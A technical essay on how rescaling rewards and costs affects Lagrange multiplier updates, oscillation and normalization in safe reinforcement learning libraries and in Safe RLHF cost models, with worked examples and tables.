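Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Stooke and colleagues introduced for multipliers, computes λ as

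λ = max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂),

where Δ is the current violation, I is the running sum of violations with a floor at zero, and ∂ is the recent increase in cost, or zero if cost has fallen. The three gains K set the weight of each term. Rescaling multiplies Δ, I and ∂ by a, so w changes by a²/ρ, just as with plain gradient steps, and all three gains need the factor ρ/a².

The table collects these results. In every row λ₀ needs the factor ρ/a, unless it is zero.

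| Rule | Starting w | Response of w | Factor for η or the gains that restores the original path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on λ | aλ₀/ρ | w moves by (a²/ρ)η(J_C − d) | ρ/a² |
| Adam on λ | aλ₀/ρ | w moves by (a/ρ)ηs | ρ/a |
| Gradient steps on log λ | aλ₀/ρ | log w moves by ρηw(J_C − d) | 1/ρ |
| Adam on log λ | aλ₀/ρ | log w moves by ηs | 1 |
| PID control | aλ₀/ρ if λ₀ enters the running sum, otherwise 0 | w contains (a²/ρ)(K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂), with Δ, I and ∂ in original units | ρ/a² |

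Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, write that PID gains rarely carry over between tasks. Units may be part of the reason, since a tenfold difference in the scale of cost requires a hundredfold difference in the gains. Their own controller also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. Like PID, it responds linearly to cost, but one of its terms has a fixed coefficient of 1, so adjusting its tunable gains cannot fully undo a change of units, although multiplying its whole output by ρ/a² would.

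Caps on the multiplier also break the scaling. OmniSafe's PID code can limit λ to a maximum if two normalization options are off, and the settings that Spoor and colleagues list include a maximum of 100. Capping λ at 100 caps w at 100a/ρ. For the robot with cost as a share of steps, that limit on w is 0.1, a quarter of the weight it needs, so the penalty would stay too weak however long the robot trained.

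### Which rule a library uses

According to its documentation, SafePO updates the Lagrange multiplier λ with Adam. OmniSafe's documentation gives the plain gradient rule, but its code passes the constraint violation to whichever optimizer the user names in the configuration. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses plain gradient steps, while *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* describes standard PPO-Lagrangian as updating λ with Adam.

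The formula printed in a paper is therefore weak evidence of which row of the table applies. Spoor and colleagues print the plain rule with η = 0.035 and ran their experiments in OmniSafe. If a running robot exceeded its limit by 400, the plain rule would add 14 to λ in a single update. That is more than the largest fixed multiplier they tried, so their runs presumably used Adam instead.

The optimizer also affects how learning rates compare. Spoor and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.035 for the ordinary multiplier and 0.0001 for the proportional and integral gains of PID control. If they used Adam for the ordinary multiplier, 0.035 is the change in λ per update, whereas the integral gain is the change per update for each unit of violation. The two methods would then change λ equally fast at a violation of 350, but at a violation of 25, Adam would change it 14 times as fast as the integral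 term.

### Why larger costs bring oscillation

Platt and Barr (1988), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, studied the same kind of multiplier for neural networks that must satisfy g = 0. They noted that multiplying g by a constant k does not change the solution. But as k grows, the network begins to oscillate around the constraint, and at still larger k it oscillates faster and takes longer to converge. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* shows the effect in hardware, where stronger constraint forces made a circuit ring before it settled.

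In constrained reinforcement learning, g is the violation J_C − d and the quantity to minimize is f = −J_R. If x stands for the policy's weights and training is continuous, the policy follows

ẋ = −∇f − λ∇g,

and λ changes at the rate ηg. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives the form that Stooke and colleagues restate:

ẍ + Aẋ + ηg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g.

This equation also describes a mass on a spring with friction. The friction A comes from the curvature of the return and the cost, and the last term is the restoring force, which pulls the policy back toward the limit.

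Multiplying the cost and the limit by a, with w fixed, leaves the product λ∇g unchanged because λ is a times smaller and the gradient is a times larger. A stays the same for the same reason. But λ now changes at the rate ηag and acts on the policy through a gradient of a∇g, so the restoring force is a²ηg∇g, which makes the spring a² times stiffer while the friction stays the same.

For a single policy weight near the solution, let G be the slope of the cost in that weight. The damping ratio, which determines whether the system overshoots, is then

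A/(2aG√η).

The cost returns to the limit without crossing it when the damping ratio is above 1, and oscillates when the ratio is below 1. Multiplying the costs by a divides the ratio by a. Multiplying the rewards by ρ multiplies the ratio by √ρ if the policy trains with Adam, which keeps the policy's speed nearly independent of ρ.

A simple model of the robot shows roughly how large the effects are. Suppose that with w held constant, the robot's average cost settles at 50 − 62.5w, or at zero if that is negative, so w = 0.4 gives a cost of 25. After each batch, the dual update changes w, and then the cost moves a fifth of the way to the level for the new w. The cost starts at 50 and w at 0, and η is 0.01 in every row.

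| Costs and limit | Effective dual step size | Damping ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.0001 | 2.8 | After 100 batches w is 0.19 and the cost is still 38.5 |
| Original | 0.01 | 0.28 | w peaks at 0.78 and the cost dips to 15.5 before both settle |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1 | 0.028 | w climbs to 48, the cost falls to 8.4, and neither ever settles |

In the last case, w ends up alternating between 0 and about 2.8 from batch to batch, and the cost between about 28 and 22. The continuous equation predicts that the oscillations slowly die away, but they persist in the model because the dual update moves w only once per batch, in steps that are too large. This happens once the designer multiplies the costs by more than about 5.4.

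The policy in the model needs about ten batches to close 90% of a gap. With costs divided by 10, w changes by about 0.02 over the first ten batches, so the policy can keep up. With costs multiplied by 10, w changes by 25 in the first batch alone. Changing the units of cost can therefore make a run violate the slow-multiplier condition of most convergence proofs, even if η stays the same.

Even when both step sizes shrink over time, a constant factor such as a² can matter for many updates. Asymptotic proofs, an approach that Spoor and colleagues trace to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar, usually have the dual step shrink faster than the policy step, so the factor eventually stops mattering. But if the policy step at update k is proportional to k^(−0.6) and the dual step to 1/k, the ratio of the dual step to the policy step falls as k^(−0.4). A dual step that is 100 times larger then needs 100,000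 times as many updates to reach the same ratio. Many implementations keep the dual step size constant, so they don't meet the proofs' assumption.

A multiplier that is much too large can also disrupt the policy's updates. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a simulated car, a policy learning rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 with λ fixed at 1, but worse with λ fixed at 5. Their theory suggests a policy step proportional to 1/(L_R + λL_C), where L_R and L_C bound how quickly the gradients of return and cost can change. L_C grows when costs are scaled up, so the safe step depends on w, and if w jumps to 60 times its proper value, the policy steps should be much smaller. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, or training the policy with Adam, only partly corrects for this.

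Because η and a² have the same effect on w, experiments with different dual step sizes also give indirect evidence about the effect of cost units. Stooke and colleagues compared integral gains of 0.001 and 0.1 on a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons. This hundredfold increase is equivalent to multiplying the costs and the limit by 10. The larger gain removed the oscillations in cost, but the robot earned less reward over the long run, and the share of weight on cost, λ/(1 + λ), kept jumping between extremes.

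In another task, the cost oscillations became faster and smaller as the gain increased. A larger gain acts like a stiffer spring, which oscillates faster and moves less under a given push, so if reward learning keeps pushing the cost upward, a large gain can hold the cost close to its limit. A steady cost curve is therefore not enough to show that the dual step size is right, because the curves of λ and return can reveal problems that don't appear in the cost curve.

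The proportional term of PID control changes this analysis, because it adds friction of its own. In the one-weight case this friction is K_P G², and rescaling multiplies it by a². The damping ratio becomes

(A + a²K_P G²)/(2aG√η),

where η now stands for the integral gain. For large a the second part dominates and the ratio rises with a, so larger costs need not bring oscillation in the continuous equation. They still strengthen the reaction to noise in the measured cost. Smaller costs have the opposite drawback, since dividing them by 10 leaves only a hundredth of the added friction.

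### Episode length and averaging as hidden scale factors

The two factors of a can differ from each other. In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, the episode cost comes from a log and the cost advantages from a separate buffer, so a change of scale may reach one and not the other. If the measured cost and the limit have scale a₁ and the costs in the penalty have scale a₂, then λ moves by ηa₁(J_C − d), and w moves by

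(a₁a₂/ρ)η(J_C − d).

A programmer might, for example, replace episode totals with per-step averages in the dual update but keep the original costs in the penalty. The robot's average is then 0.05 against a limit of 0.025, so a₁ = 0.001 and a₂ = 1. The first update raises w by 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025, which is 1,000 times less than before. Dividing the costs by 1,000 in the environment itself affects both the dual update and the penalty, so the first w is a million times smaller than the original 0.25. Dividing costs by their limit, another common choice, gives a = 1/25 and makes the effective dual step size 625 times smaller if it also affects both.

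Lengthening the episodes changes the scale even if nothing is divided. Suppose the robot's episodes last 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, its rates of reward and cost per step stay the same, and the designer doubles the limit to 50. The violation is now 50 rather than 25, so λ moves twice as far. But the best return has doubled along with the limit, so the slope λ\* is still about 0.4. The penalty for a collision should be the same as before, and the designer has to halve η to keep the original pace. Adam needs no correction because it cancels a₁ and leaves only a₂.

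Discounting reduces the total in a similar way. At a steady 0.05 per step and γ = 0.99, the robot's discounted cost is about 5, and the matching limit is 2.5. The violation is therefore about 2.5, and a dual update that uses discounted totals moves λ a tenth as far as one that uses undiscounted totals.

If episodes vary in length, averaging the cost over steps does more than rescale it. A walking robot that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 10 is well within a limit of 25 per episode, but it behaved unsafely on 10% of its steps, four times the 2.5% that the limit allows over a 1,000-step episode. The total and the average then define different constraints, and adjusting η cannot make them equivalent. *Safe RLHF* avoids this problem because its cost model scores each response once, at the last token, so a longer response does not automatically have a higher score.

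One method in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* combines totals and averages in a single dual update. It sums the usual violation and a danger score, which comes from a model that compares images with text. The violation is an episode total, but the score is a per-step average, minus a reference level and multiplied by an adjustable weight. In a 1,000-step episode, an increase of 0.02 in the average cost per step adds 20 to the violation, while the same increase in the average score adds 0.02 times the weight. The two changes have equal effect only if the weight is 1,000. Adam cannot correct this mismatch because it cancels only a factor that both terms share.

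Published settings can be ambiguous for the same reason. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their hyperparameters, and anyone who copies their integral gain into another code base has to know what that scaling applies to. A gain of 0.001 is equivalent to 0.00001 in the original units if the scaling applies to both the measured cost and the penalty, and to 0.0001 if it applies only to the penalty.

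### Testing a code base by rescaling

A developer can also use the scaling law as a test by multiplying the costs and the limit by a constant, adjusting η and λ₀ by the factors in the table of update rules, and checking that w follows the same path as before. A power of two, such as 8, is a better constant than 10 because computers can multiply by powers of two without rounding errors.

The first update is enough to identify the rule for λ. The next table gives w for the robot after that update, with λ₀ = 0 and an original η of 0.01.

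| Costs and limit | Dual step size | w with gradient steps on λ | w with Adam on λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | η | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Times 8 | η | 16 | 0.08 |
| Times 8 | η/8 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Times 8 | η/64 | 0.25 | 0.00125 |

The code takes plain gradient steps if w returns to its original value at η/64, and uses Adam if w returns to it at η/8. Any other result suggests that the change of scale was applied to only one side of the loop, or that a cap or a minimum value is interfering. OmniSafe, for instance, raises any starting multiplier below 0.00001 to that value.

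Full training runs are a stricter test because the cost scale also affects other parts of training. Cost critics must predict values eight times larger, which makes their squared errors 64 times larger. This can affect the policy directly if it shares layers with the critics, as it did in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ also changes the size of the policy's steps.

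To test the dual update alone, the developer can leave the critics unchanged and multiply only the cost advantages, the measured episode cost and the limit by 8. The developer also needs to divide the objective by 1 + w instead of 1 + λ. In a deterministic simulation with plain gradient steps, the two runs should then produce identical policies.

Rescaling the costs in the environment itself tests the whole system, but the curves can agree only approximately, and the developer has to average over several random seeds. Stooke and colleagues found approximate agreement when they scaled rewards and the integral gain by the same factor. A moderate error in η could easily go unnoticed in the final costs, because they vary widely between seeds. In Spoor and colleagues' Circle task, the ordinary multiplier gave an average cost of 19.9 at a limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 7.7 across ten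 seeds. The path of w over the first dozen updates and the number of batches before the cost first reaches the limit show the effect of η more directly.

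## Normalizing rewards and costs before learning

A designer can change the costs to suit η instead of adjusting η. Common methods are multiplying every cost by a constant, dividing by the limit, recording only whether the agent broke a rule, and dividing by a running standard deviation. The change can apply to the step costs that the policy learns from, the episode cost in the dual update, or both. The table shows five versions of the robot's first update, with 50 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, a limit of 25 and plain gradient steps at η = 0.01.

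| Treatment of cost | Cost of an unsafe step in the policy update | Violation in the dual update | λ\* | w after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Steps, totals and limit divided by 10 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 4 | 0.0025 |
| Steps, totals and limit divided by the limit | 0.04 | 1 | 10 | 0.0004 |
| Totals and limit turned into rates, steps unchanged | 1 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 0.00025 |
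| Steps standardized, totals and limit unchanged | 4.36 (a safe step costs −0.23) | 25 | 0.087 | 1.15 |

The correct w is 0.4 in every row. With the same η, the robot passes this value in one update in the last row but needs well over a thousand updates to reach it in the row above.

### Dividing by a constant or by the limit

A fixed constant, such as the cost scaling of 1/10 that Stooke and colleagues list, is the easiest change to undo, because the ratio of w to λ stays the same throughout training. But a constant chosen for one task may not suit another. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* lists results for 14 tasks, all with a cost limit of 25. Without a constraint, PPO's average return ranges from 17.5 for a car that presses buttons to 9,116 for a running humanoid, and its average cost ranges from 56 to 960. The humanoid earns about 9.5 units of return per unit of cost and the car about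 0.05. Dividing all costs by 10 does not change this 200-fold difference.

A designer could first run each task without a constraint and pick a constant from the result, but the result depends on the algorithm. On the easier goal task for a point robot, the average cost in the same table is 201 with a basic policy gradient and 46 with TRPO, an older relative of PPO.

Dividing the cost by its limit d requires no trial run. The violation becomes J_C/d − 1, which is 1 when the cost is twice the limit, and λ becomes the reward that offsets a cost equal to d. However, the same excess gives a larger violation as d approaches zero. Exceeding the limit by one unsafe step gives a violation of 0.04 when d is 25, 1 when d is 1 and 100 when d is 0.01. At d = 0, a natural limit for a serious hazard, the expression is undefined.

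Kwon and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing by a number that does not shrink with the limit. Their agents get a cost budget B₀ from a range that ends at B_max. After each episode, λ changes by

η(G_c − B₀)/B_max,

where G_c is the cost of that episode. The update still works with a budget of zero, and an excess of one unit moves λ equally far whatever the budget is.

Dividing step costs by the limit also causes problems when the limit changes during training. In some of their runs, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit from 10 to 35 after 5 million steps. If they had also divided the step costs by the limit, the cost of an unsafe step would have dropped from 0.1 to 0.029. With λ unchanged, the penalty would have become 3.5 times weaker, and the cost critic's predictions would have been 3.5 times too high until it relearned them. Dividing the violation by the limit, but not the step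 costs, avoids both problems.

### Indicator costs

Roy and colleagues argue that arbitrary cost functions make limits hard to choose. They cite earlier experiments in which researchers had to run unconstrained PPO just to learn what range of costs was typical. Their own costs are all indicators of a behavior, so the expected discounted total is

J_C = Z × (probability of the behavior at a step), with Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^T,

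where the probability gives earlier steps more weight, in line with the discount. Dividing the constraint by Z turns the limit into a rate between 0 and 1, which a designer can choose without knowing the task's typical costs. In one task the agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time and stay out of lava 99% of the time, so the limits were 0.1 for not looking and 0.01 for lava.

In practice, Roy and colleagues replace the discounted total in the dual update with the plain average of the indicator over the batch, but the critics still learn discounted sums of undivided indicators. This corresponds to the fourth row of the table.

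Expressing the cost as a rate also shows how uneven the dual update can be. With a limit of 1%, the violation can reach 0.99, but the slack is never more than 0.01. A plain dual update can therefore raise λ up to 99 times faster than it can lower it, so a penalty that grew too large while the agent was still failing may take a long time to come down. Changing the units does not help, because it multiplies the violation and the slack by the same factor.

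Indicator costs ignore severity. One policy might brush against obstacles on 25 steps of an episode, and another might crash into them at full speed on 20. If a crash does ten times the damage of a light touch, the second policy does eight times as much damage, yet its indicator cost is lower. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar effect from clipping rewards in video games. An early game-playing system clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1, so eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man counted as 1 even when it was worth 1,600 points. The system maximized how often it scored instead of how much, which sometimes led to very different play. A designer can recover some severity by adding a second indicator for hard collisions with a stricter limit, but that adds another multiplier to learn.

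Indicators also make it easy to require a behavior instead of forbidding it, because 1 minus the indicator is still an indicator. Flipping the sign of the cost instead would turn a penalty into a bonus. Roy and colleagues warn that a bonus at every step can teach an agent to prolong an episode, and that a penalty at every step can teach it to end the episode early. Subtracting a running mean from the costs can accidentally create the same kind of incentive.

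### Running means and standard deviations

OmniSafe's normalizer keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation s of all values received since training began. It updates both with each new value, then subtracts μ from the value and divides by s or 0.01, whichever is larger. The reward and cost wrappers also clip the result to between −5 and 5.

Dividing by a standard deviation adapts to any task, but the scale factors now change during training. With s_r for rewards and s_c for costs, ρ is 1/s_r and a is 1/s_c, so that

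w = λs_r/s_c.

Suppose s_r doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 as the robot learns to reach goals, while the unsafe share of all steps so far falls from 5% to 3%, which takes s_c from 0.218 to 0.171. Without clipping, a constant λ would then weight raw cost relative to raw reward about 2.6 times as heavily as before. The dual update can correct this, but it lowers λ only when the cost is below the limit, so the robot is more cautious than necessary for a while.

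In OmniSafe, the drift slows over time because the normalizer weights all past values equally. After a million steps, a new batch of 20,000 is only about 2% of the data. A normalizer that favors recent values would follow the policy more closely, but the exchange rate between reward and cost would keep changing.

Clipping also happens to stop most of the drift in s_c when costs are indicators. If a share p of steps is unsafe, an unsafe step has a normalized cost of √((1 − p)/p), which exceeds OmniSafe's clipping threshold of 5 once p is below about 3.8%. The robot's limit is 2.5%, so the wrapper would start clipping before the robot met its constraint. The difference in normalized cost between an unsafe and a safe step would be 4.6 at an unsafe rate of 5%, and 5.1 at a rate of 1%, where it would be 10 without clipping. Clipping does harm when costs measure severity, since a rare disaster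 may count no more than a moderate accident.

Clipping can also distort rewards. Safety Gym gives small rewards for moving toward the goal and a large one for reaching it. If the robot got a reward of 1 on 20 steps of an episode and almost 0 on the rest, each reward of 1 would normalize to about 7 and the wrapper would clip it to 5, which may change the optimal policy.

Scaling the episode totals as well can do more damage. Suppose a designer divides them by s_c but leaves the limit at 25. In the original units, the limit becomes 25s_c, which is 5.4 when 5% of steps are unsafe. As the robot becomes safer, s_c falls and the limit gets stricter. If s_c follows the current policy, the robot meets the limit only when it averages about 0.6 unsafe steps per episode, one-fortieth of the 25 the designer intended.

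Subtracting the mean raises a separate problem when episodes differ in length. For an episode of T steps with total cost C, the normalized costs add up to

(C − μT)/s_c.

Subtracting μ from the cost of each step lowers an episode's total by μT, where T is the episode's length. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, this reduction is the same for all policies, and the designer can lower the limit by the same amount. If lengths vary, longer episodes get a larger reduction. Suppose a walking robot has a limit of 25 and μ = 0.05. An episode in which it walks for 1,000 steps at a total cost of 40 exceeds the limit, but has a centered total of 40 − 50 = −10. If it instead falls after 100 steps at a total cost of 10, it stays within the limit, but the centered total is higher, at 10 − 5 = 5. No limit on the centered total would allow the second episode and forbid the first. Dividing by s_c without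 subtracting μ avoids this problem.

Centering rewards changes the value of staying upright in the same way. SafePO's documentation reports that normalizing observations helped consistently but normalizing rewards did not, particularly for the walking robots Hopper and Walker2d. SafePO's sample code normalizes only the observations. The documentation gives no reason for the difference, but episodes in both tasks end early if the robot falls. A normalizer like OmniSafe's would make below-average rewards negative, so each step with such a reward would count against staying upright.

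### Normalized step costs with raw episode costs

In OmniSafe, a setting called cost_normalize switches on the cost wrapper. The policy and the dual update then use different costs, as the source code shows:

1. The wrapper saves the original cost of each step under a separate name and passes on the normalized cost.
2. OmniSafe's code for collecting data stores the normalized cost in the buffer, from which the cost critic learns and the library computes cost advantages.
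3. The same code adds up the original costs to get the logged episode cost, which drives the dual update.

So the mismatch does occur, but it has the advantage that the limit keeps its original meaning. A cost of 25 per episode is still 25 unsafe steps, however the normalizer drifts. The strength of the penalty does change. In the notation for separate scale factors, a₁ is 1 and a₂ is 1/s_c, so with unscaled rewards the effective dual step size is η/s_c. For the robot, ignoring clipping, this is 4.6 times the original step size at first and more later. Standardizing the cost advantages after the critic would cancel this factor.

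Subtracting the mean is a more serious problem, because the policy is then trained to lower the centered cost while the dual update uses the raw cost. If μ is 0.05 and a walking robot is unsafe on 4% of its steps, every 100 steps it adds to an episode lower its centered cost by 1 but raise its raw cost by 4. When the raw cost exceeds the limit, λ rises, which strengthens the incentive to prolong the episode and can push the raw cost up further. This continues until the rate of unsafe steps falls or episodes reach the time limit. Tasks with a fixed episode length, such as Safety Gym's navigation tasks, do not have this problem.

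Kwon and colleagues also combine normalized predictions with raw episode costs, but without the drift. They compute their divisor, the standard deviation of the training costs, only once, and they do not subtract a mean. B_max is also fixed, so λ has the same meaning throughout a deployment. Computing the constant in advance requires data from similar tasks, which they have because their policy learns from recorded histories. A new agent has no such data at the start, but a designer could run the normalizer for a few batches and then freeze it.

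### The scale of the critic's errors

The size of the costs also affects the cost critic, because its squared errors grow with a². Van Hasselt and colleagues trace how larger targets affect a network trained by plain gradient steps. The last layer multiplies the features from the earlier layers by its weights. Its update is proportional to the error, which is reasonable because larger targets need larger weights. The updates to earlier layers are proportional to the error times the last layer's weights, and both grow with the targets. Doubling the costs therefore makes these updates four times larger, although the features do not need to change.

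Scaling costs matters most when a policy and its critics share layers, as they did in Stooke and colleagues' experiments. On one button task, their cost limit was 200 per episode, or 0.2 per step. At that rate, with γ = 0.99, the critic has to predict about 20. Scaling costs by 1/10 reduces this to 2 and the squared errors by a factor of 100. They do not explain their cost scaling, but keeping the critic's loss from dominating updates to the shared layers would be a good reason for it.

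Gradient clipping can spread the problem beyond the shared layers. Many implementations shrink the whole gradient if its length exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the policy's part of the gradient has length 3, and the cost critic's part has length 4 at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so clipping shortens the policy's part to 0.6. If costs are ten times larger and the critic's part grows to 400, clipping shortens the policy's part to only 0.0075. Adam can restore the step size for weights that belong to the policy alone if the shrinkage is steady. It cannot do this in the shared layers because almost all of the gradient there now comes from the critic.

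A critic with its own network and its own optimizer is much less sensitive to the scale of its targets. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), a study of normalization in game-playing agents, found that Adam seemed to cancel many of the scale differences when a network made a single value prediction. It could not test this properly against plain gradient steps, because agents trained that way played at roughly random level. Adam does not remove the effect of scale entirely, because its steps are about the same size regardless of the targets' scale. A critic that starts near zero therefore needs more updates to reach a prediction of 200 than one of 2.

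Van Hasselt and colleagues introduced PopArt (Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets), which normalizes the critic's targets instead of the costs. The critic's network outputs a normalized prediction g, and the actual prediction is σg + μ, where μ and σ are the running mean and standard deviation of the targets. The network learns from normalized errors, so the size of its updates no longer depends on the targets' units.

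Updating μ and σ alone would change every prediction the critic makes. Suppose μ is 3, σ is 2 and g is 1 for some state, so the critic predicts a future cost of 5. If new data move μ to 5 and σ to 4, the same g would give 9. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer's weights W and offset b at the same moment:

W ← (σ/σ_new)W, b ← (σb + μ − μ_new)/σ_new.

In the example, g becomes (2 × 1 + 3 − 5)/4 = 0, and the prediction is 4 × 0 + 5 = 5, as before. Updating the statistics before learning from a new target also limits the damage from a sudden large cost. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, every normalized target lies between −100 and 100.

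A constrained agent needs separate statistics for reward and cost. Similarly, *Return-based Scaling* keeps separate statistics for each prediction in networks with several value predictions. Actor-critic versions may also order the steps differently. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) updates the policy and critic first, then the statistics, then the last layer, and reports that updating the statistics first was unnecessary.

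PopArt solves the scaling problem for the critic but not for the multiplier. Its final predictions are in the original units, so cost advantages computed from them still grow with a, and the dual update still follows the a²/ρ law. If an algorithm also divides the advantages by σ, the policy's updates no longer depend on the original units, but the exchange rate drifts with σ, as it does under a running normalizer. Whether to divide by σ depends on whether the designer wants λ to have a constant meaning.

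### Cost models learned from preferences

In language model training, the cost often comes from another model, and no one chooses its units directly. For *Safe RLHF*, annotators compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labeled each response safe or unsafe. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels.

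The comparisons determine the scale of the scores. If two responses have costs C₁ and C₂, the cost model treats the probability that annotators find the first more harmful as

1/(1 + exp(−(C₁ − C₂))).

Score differences are in log-odds, so they depend on how consistent the annotators are. If 73% of annotators consider one response more harmful, the two scores should be about 1 apart. With clearer guidelines, 95% might agree about the same pair, and the scores would be about 2.9 apart. The cost scale factor a would then be about 3, even though the responses are no more harmful than before.

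Comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies on the scale, because adding the same number to every score leaves the differences unchanged. *Safe RLHF* adds a term based on the safety labels to the cost model's training loss. The term treats 1/(1 + exp(−C)) as the probability that a response with cost score C is harmful, so a positive score means unsafe and a negative score means safe. The reward model has no such term, so its zero has no meaning.

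A meaningful zero makes several of the usual normalizations unsuitable. If the average cost early in training is 3, subtracting it would change the score of a probably harmful response from 1 to −2. Dividing by the limit is also impossible because the basic limit is an average score of zero, though adding a constant to the average score can make the limit stricter or looser. Dividing by a standard deviation would at least preserve the zero.

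The average can still meet the constraint when many responses are harmful. If 80% of responses score −2 and 20% score +8, the average is zero and the constraint holds, although one response in five is very probably harmful. *Safe RLHF* originally aimed for a score of at most zero on every response, but constrained the average instead because a guarantee for every response is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning. An indicator cost would have counted the 20% directly, regardless of how far above zero they scored.

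The normalization that *Safe RLHF* applies during policy training is the division of the combined objective by 1 + λ. It also splits the penalty for drifting from the original model equally between reward and cost. If k is that penalty at full strength, the reward becomes r − k/2 and the cost becomes c + k/2, which gives

[(r − k/2) − λ(c + k/2)]/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − k/2.

The drift penalty therefore has the same weight no matter how large λ grows. The dual update uses a moving average of the cost model's scores, which exclude the drift penalty, so the limit applies only to harm.

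The scale of the scores can also change between training rounds. *Safe RLHF* trained new reward and cost models on new comparisons in each of its three rounds. The same λ could therefore penalize the same harm by a different amount in each round. To compare the resulting language models, *Safe RLHF* scored them all with one unified pair of reward and cost models.

Later work has mostly kept these units. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, uses the same division by 1 + λ, includes the drift penalty in both reward and cost, and updates log λ using a moving average of the cost model's scores. Gradient steps on log λ cancel the units of cost except in the starting value, so more consistent annotators would mainly affect the penalty's initial strength.

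Other successors change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires safety with high confidence instead of on average, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model frozen and trades reward against cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty in place of an adjustable multiplier. This removes the dual step size and its dependence on units, but also the mechanism that would correct a badly scaled penalty.

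## Standardizing reward and cost advantages separately

A program can also rescale the advantages instead of the rewards and costs, after the critics have estimated the advantages and before the policy learns from them. Many versions of PPO do this to keep policy updates a steady size. When there is a cost as well as a reward, the program can rescale the two advantages separately or rescale their combination, and the choice changes what λ means. The dual update is the same either way because it uses episode costs, not advantages.

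### Four ways to combine advantages

Let μ_R and σ_R be the mean and standard deviation of the reward advantages in a batch, and μ_C and σ_C those of the cost advantages. A program can then combine the two in four ways:

- Raw advantages: A_R − λA_C
- Joint standardization: (A_R − λA_C − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the mixture A_R − λA_C
- Separate standardization: (A_R − μ_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − μ_C)/σ_C
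- Standardized reward with centered cost: (A_R − μ_R)/σ_R − λ(A_C − μ_C)

Subtracting the means does not change the expected policy gradient, so the trade-off between reward and cost depends only on the ratio of the weight on A_C to the weight on A_R. Joint standardization divides both weights by s, so the ratio is still λ. Separate standardization makes the weights λ/σ_C and 1/σ_R, so the ratio is λσ_R/σ_C. If the program standardizes the reward advantages but only centers the cost advantages, the ratio is λσ_R.

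The next table lists these weights. It also lists the effective penalty weight w after a designer multiplies rewards by ρ and costs by a, with σ_R and σ_C still in the original units. The last two columns use the drift from the earlier example, in which σ_R rises from 0.2 to 1 during training while σ_C falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

| Treatment | Weight on raw cost | w after rescaling | w early, λ = 1 | w late, λ = 1 |
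|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | λ | aλ/ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Joint standardization | λ | aλ/ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Separate standardization | λσ_R/σ_C | λσ_R/σ_C | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Standardized reward, centered cost | λσ_R | aλσ_R | 0.2 | 1 |

Separate standardization makes w independent of the units, but w then changes with the policy. In the example, w grows tenfold while λ stays at 1. With raw advantages and λ = 0.25, the robot's move through a hazard had a combined advantage of 0.90, so training encouraged it. With separate standardization and the late values of σ_R and σ_C, w is 0.83 and the combined advantage is −0.24 in the original units, so a code base that scales advantages this way would discourage the move at the same λ.

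Joint standardization keeps the exchange rate unchanged and fixes the total spread at 1. If σ_R and σ_C are equal and the two advantages are uncorrelated, the reward part has a spread of only 0.1 when λ = 10. Dividing by 1 + λ has a similar effect, but its strength depends on the units, whereas joint standardization gives the same result in any units. If a program does both, the division has no effect because s shrinks by the same factor.

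With separate standardization, the standard deviation of the combined advantage is √(1 + λ² − 2λr), where r is the correlation between reward and cost advantages. It grows with λ, so programs still need to divide by 1 + λ or something similar. But λ now has no units, so the division no longer depends on the units of reward or cost.

Giving the reward and cost advantages equal spreads does not give them equal influence on the policy. When the robot chose between the short and long routes, the raw penalty made it indifferent at λ = 5, both when the hazards had a small gap in cost and when they were random. With separate standardization, the small gap needs only λ = 1, because dividing by its small spread enlarges it. The random hazards still need λ = 5, because most of their spread is luck, and dividing by it also shrinks the real difference between the routes.

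### One factor of a instead of two

With plain gradient steps, multiplying the costs and the limit by a makes λ move by ηa(J_C − d). Under separate standardization, w = λσ_R/σ_C, so w moves by

aη(σ_R/σ_C)(J_C − d).

Standardizing the advantages removes the factor of a from the penalty, but the factor from the measured violation remains. If the robot's costs are ten times larger, its first update raises λ from 0 to 2.5 instead of 0.25. If σ_R = σ_C in the original units, w is then 2.5, whereas with raw advantages it would be 25. Dividing η by 10 restores the original path, with no change to the starting value of λ.

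The next table lists the factor by which rescaling multiplies the step taken from the same w. The step is measured in w, or in log w for the rule that updates log λ.

| Rule for λ | Raw or joint | Separate | Standardized reward, centered cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps on λ | a²/ρ | a | a² |
| Adam on λ | a/ρ | 1 | a |
| Gradient steps on log λ | ρ | a | 1 |

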